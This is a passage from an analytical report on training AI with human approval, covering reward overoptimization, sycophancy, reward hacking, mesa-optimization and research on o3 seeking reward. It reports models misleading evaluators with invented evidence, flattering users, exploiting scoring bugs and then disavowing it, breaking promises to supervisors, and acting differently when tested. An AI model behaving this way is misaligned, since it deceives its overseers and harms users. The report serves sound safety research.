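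An ideal observer theorist could say that the facts about the lung matter because the observer cares about them. Kawall's discussion of a strange case makes this harder to accept. Suppose an ideal observer's approval of a white lie depended on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall admits this is possible but thinks we deserve some explanation of why an observer would react this way before we take it seriously. If approval made acts right, the observer would need no justification for caring about the weather. We ask for one because we expect a good observer to respond to things that already matter, such as suffering or deceit. Hare's archangel, whom Kawall counts as an ideal observer, responds to the preferences of everyone affected, so those preferences can explain why the archangel's verdict is right without appeal to the archangel's approval.

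The definition also makes it harder to say what counts as a better overseer. Suppose a doctor learns about a patient's fear of surgery before seeing the survival statistics and favours one treatment, but would have favoured the other if she had learned the same facts in the opposite order. Someone who treats approval as evidence of what is right can say that at least one of these judgments is mistaken and look for further evidence. But if approval defines what is right, they need a reason to prefer one order of learning to the other, and cannot appeal to which order leads to the right answer.

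These difficulties do not refute ideal observer theories, but the argument for using approval does not require those theories to be false. Premise 1 requires only a criterion other than the approval the system actually uses. An ideal observer theorist can agree that the company's doctors approved of ten wrong answers, because an observer who knew everything would have rejected them. But if the company defined right answers as those that well-informed overseers approve of, and then declared its own doctors well informed, it could no longer call those ten answers wrong.

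## What happens when a learner searches for approved actions

The argument for relying on approval assumes that the doctors' accuracy is fixed. They approve of the right answer in 90 decisions out of 100, so the company lets their approval decide. This reasoning is usually safe for a person following a rule of thumb, because the cases in which the rule fails come up about as often as they did when somebody checked it. Someone who wears a seat belt may know that belts do harm in a few collisions, but doesn't go looking for those collisions.

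People sometimes look for exceptions, which is why Hare wanted principles firm enough to withstand self-serving reasoning. But a person can think of only so many excuses, while approval training can try millions of answers and makes the ones that score well more common. If overseers mistakenly approve of certain answers, training tends to reach those answers and make them frequent, even if they were rare at first. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 would have come up about 2,000 times in the two million rounds that Ziegler and colleagues ran.

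### One action in 1,000

Suppose that one available action in 1,000 fools the overseer. It gets the highest approval but is worth −10, while the best ordinary action is worth 1. An agent picks $n$ actions at random and takes the most approved of them. To keep the sum simple, assume that it always has an ordinary action worth 1 to fall back on. It then gets 1 if none of the $n$ actions fools the overseer and −10 otherwise, so the expected value is

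$$E(n)=0.999^{n}\times 1+(1-0.999^{n})\times(-10)=11\times 0.999^{n}-10$$

| Options considered | Chance that one of them fools the overseer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −5.96 |

The expected value falls below zero at 96 options. The overseer is equally fallible in every row, and an auditor who checked 100 random actions would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. Premise 2, that acting on approval does better than any other available procedure, may therefore be true of an assistant that chooses between two drafts but false of one that chooses among 1,000, even if the same doctors judge both.

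When $\beta$, which sets the penalty for divergence, is small, reinforcement learning can have the same effect without a list of options. Suppose the fooling answer starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and scores one point more than every other answer, and each of the others is worth 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the fooling answer 0.3% of the time, and the expected value is 0.97. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives it 96% of the time, and the expected value is −9.5.

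Even if approval and value go together before a learner searches for approved actions, the search can lead to worse actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4 but the highest reward, 0.64. Higher reward still goes with higher acceptability across the outputs the model normally produces. Choosing the highest-reward output from four samples raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but choosing it from 100 lowers the average to 0.47.

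### Optimizing against a copy of the judge

In most approval training, the learner pursues the approval that a reward model predicts. Its search can exploit both the reward model's mistakes about what people like and people's mistakes about what is good. Research on overoptimization, which means pursuing a measure so hard that what it was meant to track gets worse, has mostly measured the reward model's mistakes.

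Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human judgments by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the score from the gold model rose and then fell as optimization continued.

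If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves describe the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, after which the search does more harm than good. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at values up to 60,000.

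Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one but overoptimized by about as much. Gao and colleagues also considered a simple explanation, that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Some of the search would then go into selecting favorable noise, but the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than such noise.

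Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a finding that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-$n$.

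Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their idealized model, the gain in true quality over the starting model can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A developer who wants to double the safe amount of optimization must roughly square the number of comparisons.

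Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies.

In all these experiments, the gold standard is right by definition. More comparisons make the proxy a better copy of the judge, including the judge's mistakes. If the gold standard were the emphysema patient's own ratings, a perfect reward model would give the surgery answer a high score, and no amount of data from that patient would change this. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether a search exploits the judges' own mistakes.

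### Evaluators who get worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks of this kind. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, they trained one model on rewards learned from people's judgments of these arguments, and another on rewards learned from chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

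The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
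|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. After a model was trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazy. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either, because a model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness became more accurate and misled people much less often when it was wrong.

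The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier models had often contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators struggled to follow it and wrote their own tests instead. Faulty programs often passed those tests, so obscure code could win approval even though nobody had set out to reward obscurity.

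These were small models by today's standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. But the result is a problem for anyone who measures overseers' accuracy once and then trains on their approval. The company's figure of 90 right answers in 100 measures how well the doctors judged the answers they saw at the time. Training changes the answers, and it may favour those that the doctors misjudge. To keep premise 3, the company would have to check answers from the newly trained model against something other than the doctors' opinion.

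### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, is the best-known way for a model to win approval it doesn't deserve. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user expressed doubt, they often dropped correct answers, and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

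To see whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Even the strongest features changed that likelihood by only about six percentage points.

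A small bias can matter more when someone searches for answers that exploit it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated flattering answers to people who held them, using another preference model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

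Using that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same process can push either way. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $q$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing with it. In this report's notation, optimization changes that chance by

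$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)}{q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger and less common if $m_0$ is. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can then outweigh the rest, even if corrections score better on average.

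Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score answers to many factual questions, with 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so a harder search amplified the reward model's existing bias. They add that sycophancy is hardly amplified when the starting model rarely agrees, but this depends on the strength of optimization. In the earlier example, the fooling answer started at 0.1% and still reached 96%.

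Researchers have recently questioned how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models learned first from general text, then by imitating example answers, and then from preferences. On every test, a model's sycophancy score just before preference training was already at least 92% of its score just after. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check raised the rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

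Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. They also measured the model's lead for its own answer before the claim was added, since a model may change its answer less often only because it was more certain. Models trained only on general text already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source, but they mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected. Every model with further training gave way more often than the model it started from. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as doubtful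 ones.

Scores like these also depend on how researchers word the challenge and who judges the reply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) raises both problems for one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used. In that test, the user objects with reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues used an objection without either, which may be why Yang's untrained models gave way so much more.

Together, these studies show that a model's sycophancy doesn't prove that its training searched for approval. Approval may still be a cause, because whoever wrote the example answers may also have been trying to please. The new evidence also doesn't undermine Sharma and colleagues' point that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained out what was already there when reinforcement learning began, which theirs did not do. OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update after adding a signal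 that favored sycophancy more.

### Cheating on tasks

Agents that work on software and other long tasks often earn their rewards from automatic checks, and a search can exploit those checks too. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. The models could identify this as something users would not want, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

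Counts of cheating do not measure approval-seeking, because an agent can break a task's rules without pleasing anybody, and an assistant that never cheats may still flatter its users. Cheating is also hard to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another language model to look for such cases and treats its counts as lower bounds, because that model may miss some.

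### Searching less

If searching too hard causes the trouble, developers could limit the search. In the example where one action in 1,000 fools the overseer, an agent that considers ten options does well. If one in 100 did, ten options would already be slightly too many. Developers can't use the approval score to decide where to stop, because it can keep rising after the true value has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold score. A company would need hospital records or other evidence about patients.

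Penalizing drift from the starting model is the usual way to limit the search during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from drifting as far, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. They warned that this result might depend on the details of their set-up.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a drift penalty can fail more completely. It treats the score as true value plus an error and examines how common very large errors are among the starting model's answers. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly scores a million points, and all the others score about zero. A policy that gives this answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by about 99 points. Its divergence from the starting model is less than 0.0004, compared with 6.9 for a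 policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave once in 1,000 times. The policy gets a large reward with almost no drift penalty, and the rest of its answers are no better than before.

If errors have a heavy tail, there are always rarer answers that the score overrates even more, so a policy can earn as high an average score as we like with as little divergence as we like. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes true value grow without limit too. They tested a reward model on 16,000 texts from a chat model and found that the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails.

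However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. When they are not independent, a hard search can do damage even without a heavy tail. In the case of the one action in 1,000, approval has an upper limit, so there is no heavy tail, but the search still does damage because the overseer makes the largest mistake about the worst action.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, which subtracts points whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is the smallest that keeps such agreement from rising above its starting level. They prove that, of all policies meeting this condition, the resulting one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a search may exploit the detector's mistakes in turn. It would also help little in models like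 those Yang and colleagues tested, which were about as sycophantic before preference training as after.

### Agents that do not aim at high marks

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake to build agents that aim at a grader's output at all. Suppose we want an agent to make diamonds, and we have it choose whichever plan a clever person would expect to yield the most. This agent cares about the person's estimate, so if it finds a plan that would produce no diamonds but would trick the person into expecting a great many, it has reason to choose it. An agent that cared about diamonds would have no reason to choose that plan. It might also avoid searching through every possible plan, because it would foresee finding some that merely looked good to it.

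Turner's objection applies to Christiano's Arthur. Christiano hoped that internal approval direction would keep Arthur from looking for Hugh's blind spots, but Turner would rather have an agent that was never trying to get high ratings.

Critics reply that an agent that cares about diamonds must still predict how many a plan will yield, and a bad plan can lead it to predict too many. They add that a careful grader could mark down any plan that seemed likely to trick it. Turner answers that an agent seeking high marks and an agent that cares about diamonds would come up with different plans. Training that rewards high marks teaches the first agent about the grader's weaknesses. The second has mostly learned about diamonds, so it might fool itself by accident but would not try to.

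This seems right about the agents Turner describes, but it leaves open how to produce such an agent. In one of his examples, a child grows up to value working hard. Critics ask why the child wouldn't learn to value something similar instead, such as being challenged, and enrol in ever harder courses with ever worse results. Turner thinks instilling the right values is easier than making a grader that can withstand a determined search, while his critics expect both to be hard.

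The proposal also covers only the agent's own search. If developers keep adjusting a model according to how its answers score, training will keep selecting answers that overseers wrongly like, whatever the model cares about. The models that Wen and colleagues trained need not have been trying to fool anyone, because the updates made high-scoring answers more common regardless of why the models gave them.

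## What a trained model ends up acting on

Developers who train a model on approval reward its answers regardless of the reasons behind them. They choose the training signal but not what the model learns to act on, and they would not know what that is even if overseers approved of the right answer every time.

A search can go wrong because overseers misjudge some answers. Training can go wrong even if overseers judge every answer correctly, because the model may have learned to act on something that merely accompanied good answers.

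### Three coding assistants

Suppose a software company trains three coding assistants on the same tasks. Each task comes with tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its result against the expected one. Reviewers approve of code that passes the tests. All the tests used in training are correct, so code that passes them is also what the user needs.

One assistant, the approval-seeker, predicts what reviewers will approve of and writes that. Another, the helper, works out what would serve the user and writes that. A third, the habit-follower, runs the tests and changes the code until they pass. This routine earned approval in the past, and the assistant follows it without predicting what reviewers will approve of or what would serve the user. All three write the same code in every training task, so the company cannot tell them apart by their approval scores.

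A hospital pharmacist asks a trained model for a function that converts doses from milligrams to millilitres. One of the pharmacist's tests has a misplaced decimal point and gives the answer as 50 ml instead of 5 ml. Code can pass this test only by including a special case that returns the wrong dose.

| Situation | Approval-seeker | Helper | Habit-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests are correct | Correct dose | Correct dose | Correct dose |
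| One test is wrong and reviewers won't notice | Wrong dose | Correct dose and a warning | Wrong dose |
| One test is wrong and reviewers will notice | Correct dose and a warning | Correct dose and a warning | Wrong dose |

Railton's counterfactual condition requires an agent to change how it acts if it comes to think its current behaviour is indefensible. The helper comes closest to meeting it. It passes tests because this normally gives users working software, and it stops when it sees that passing a test would put a patient at risk. The approval-seeker also changes its behaviour, but in response to the reviewers' opinion, so it would supply wrong doses if they began to approve of them. The habit-follower keeps acting the same way until somebody retrains it, whatever it learns about the dose or the reviewers.

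Even the helper meets only a narrow version of the condition, because it cares only about the user's interests. If the pharmacist asked for code to hide dispensing errors from patients, the helper might write it. Meeting the condition also depends on what the assistant notices, as it did for Juan. A helper that missed the misplaced decimal point might supply the same wrong dose as the others.

### Learned optimizers

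*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in a bottle, because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything itself.

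Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, and its behaviour may not reveal this. The habit-follower resembles the bottle cap. The approval-seeker and the helper are learned optimizers if they search through possible programs for the one that scores best by some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such models mesa-optimizers, from the Greek for "below", because another optimizer, the training algorithm, produced them.

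If a learned optimizer does the best it can by its own objective, two formulas describe the situation:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big]\qquad\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the training objective $O_{\text{base}}$, here approval. The model selects its policy using its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training scores only the policy, so two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

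In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both succeed in these mazes. If a new maze has blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that seeks red things will go to those objects instead. Because it can still navigate well, it may do more damage than an agent that gets lost.

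More varied mazes would separate these two agents, but information that identifies the right objective does not always help. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light, not the press. But an agent that values presses and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can. They earn the same reward, so training does not select between them. Similarly, a coding assistant might know exactly what its developers want and still act on something else.

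Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a substitute for the real objective. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. A child who cared only about that would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much easier. Evolution made this reasoning unnecessary by producing creatures that care about things that usually went with reproduction.

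Hare recommended simple principles for much the same reason, but people who follow them can return to the critical level and ask whether a principle still serves its purpose. Evolution selected people for reproduction without making them committed to it as a goal. Many people know they could have more children and decide not to.

Better information can even make a model with the wrong objective behave worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake. When it learns that the dirt still exists, it no longer has a reason to clean. We can expect learning more to improve an agent's decisions only if the agent has the right objective.

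These examples show what could happen but not how often it does. Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood, and they offer evolution only as an analogy.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that there is no general reason why reinforcement learning should produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If he is right, the approval-seeker is not necessarily the usual result of approval training, though it is natural to expect a model trained to get reward to come to want it.

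The argument starts from the claim that reward during training strengthens the thinking that led to it. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy the first bite. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens the thought "this will be rewarding" only if you were thinking that. Similarly, a robot that earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin has probably been processing information about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and put it away.

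Suppose the robot later learns that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. Turner asks why the robot would want to press it. Training has not strengthened any habit of acting for the sake of the reward. If the robot now cares about putting rubbish away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with high reward. If an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Turner, too, cites evolution to show that selecting for something is not enough to make an agent want it.

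This is a good argument against treating reward-seeking as inevitable, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. It depends on what the agent was already thinking about when the reward arrived. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that exploit them, so it may already produce thoughts about grading that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that the effect of starting from such a model still needed analysis. He has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely, partly for this reason.

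Turner also conceded that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because such thoughts can help with both mazes and sonnets, while knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes. A later note limits the essay to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a built-in model of the world for planning. Hubinger and colleagues' work suggests that even these methods could produce a network that plans, and that it might plan to get reward.

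### Which motives training favours

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model's motivations as the result of selection. A model contains many patterns of computation that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. To predict which motives will survive, we can work out what each would make the model do and how training on that behaviour would change the motive's influence.

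A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A model that seeks reward fits this training perfectly. A model with a distant aim that it can promote only if developers keep using it also fits, because it has a reason to earn high rewards. A combination of narrower motives and habits can also earn the maximum reward if it covers every kind of training task.

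Developers usually want none of these motives, and the one they do want may earn less reward. An agent that aims to pass only correct tests will lose reward whenever a test is wrong. The company in the earlier example avoided this problem by using only correct tests in training. If some had been wrong, the helper would have earned less approval than the approval-seeker.

A small difference in how often two motives earn approval can become a large difference in their influence. Suppose that 2% of the training tasks contain a wrong test that reviewers miss, so the approval-seeker earns approval every time and the helper 98% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each motive's influence by the share of approval it earns. If both begin with equal influence, the approval-seeking motive will have about 7.5 times as much after 100 rounds. If the helpful motive begins with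 100 times as much influence, it will still have about 13 times as much after 100 rounds, and the approval-seeking motive will not overtake it until round 228.

Real training is much messier, but the example shows why the starting point matters as well as the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence. Current models still behave much like the models they started from, and many probably never learn certain ways to exploit their rewards because they never try them during training. A developer can also give the intended motive an advantage by describing it clearly in documents the model learns from.

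Varied training tends to favor broad motives over habits. If a model trains on 200 kinds of task for 500 rounds each, a habit that suits only one kind can be strengthened at most 500 times, while a motive that helps with every kind can be strengthened 100,000 times. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a model has no suitable habit yet when it meets a new kind of task, but a model that works out what earns reward can do well immediately. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, however, a few narrow motives may be enough.

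The helper's motive is also general, since an assistant can ask what would serve the user in any task. Variety in tasks therefore favours both the helper and the approval-seeker over the habit-follower. The approval-seeker's advantage over the helper comes mainly from flaws in human approval. Developers also test models before release and may retrain or discard those that behave badly. This reduces the approval-seeker's advantage to the extent that the tests reveal its motive.

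### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To distinguish the approval-seeker from the other two assistants, we changed what reviewers would notice and checked whether the code changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is usually an automated process, so the approval comes from a stand-in for a person.

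The researchers trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader rewarded. Telling a model this directly would have been a poor test, because the model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. The documents did not describe how AI systems behaved, so a model could not appear to be a reward-seeker just by copying behavior it had read about.

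Belief about the grader was not enough by itself. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader preferred style $f$ and the other authority preferred the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. They then measured

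$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy used style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A habit-follower would use the same style in both copies and have a gap of zero. A model that cared about what the other authority wanted would have a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think the training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The method is therefore better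 at detecting changes in a model than at deciding close cases.

They applied it to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The later stages favored the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some programming tasks and uncertain on others. It concerned harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

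Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. Some copies learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
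|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late-stage model had broken its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. The main change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The copy that learned this kept its promise even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. It behaved well because of what it believed about the grader, as the approval-seeker does when reviewers check the tests, but someone who saw only this copy might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

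A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simpler example that the researchers picked for its clarity. A user asked a late-stage o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text showed that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

This research also helps to separate exploiting reward from seeking it, which people often confuse. For example, a model may have learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip without representing a grader at all. It would be following a bad habit rather than seeking approval. But the two tendencies can go together. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their rewards. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style of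 code, and in the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

These findings do not show that the released o3 was a reward-seeker, since it went through further training. Its developers also cannot tell whether it was one just by watching it behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who studied the same training run at OpenAI, tested models on a task that tempted them to falsify records. Between the late stage and release, the rate of misbehaviour on this task fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the model wrote about grading and oversight much less often. They could not yet say whether it had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

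Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what a model acts on, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and argues that Anthropic should say how those choices changed. Reading a model's written reasoning is not a sure check either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

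### When the same act means something different

A flawed reward may teach a model more than how to exploit the flaw. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studies models that learn to exploit rewards in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. Højmark and colleagues describe the result of this and related work as a spread of misbehaviour. Models trained on open reward hacking later behaved worse in situations unlike those where they learned it. They had come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

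Suppose reviewers reward the pharmacist's assistant for the exception that returns the wrong dose. The assistant might learn a narrow lesson, such as "add an exception when a test keeps failing". It might also learn that passing inspection matters more than the patient, and apply that lesson when it writes a safety report. Reviewers approve the same code in either case, so we can't tell from the approval alone which lesson it learned.

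The spread can also be limited. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that aimed to exploit rewards when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. A company that tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. A model can also think more and more about reward without becoming bad in general. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* on the o3 training run, they found no misbehaviour, possibly because successful reward hacking had been rare in that part of its training. The model did misbehave on other tasks.

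Several groups, including MacDiarmid and colleagues, have tried a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developers leave the flawed reward as it is but tell the model in its training instructions that it may exploit the flaw. Højmark and colleagues say that this partly prevents the harm, because the rewarded behaviour is now closer to what the developers asked for.

Permission to cheat could make a model behave better. Suppose a user asks the assistant to "write a function that gives the correct dose", and it earns approval for code that passes a faulty test. It has disobeyed the instructions and harmed the user's project, so training strengthens whatever made it put approval first. Now suppose the user explains that "this is an exercise, nobody will use the code, and any way of passing the tests is acceptable". The assistant writes the same code and earns the same approval, but it has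 done what the user asked. An assistant trying to help would have written that code too, so training no longer strengthens approval-seeking over helpfulness.

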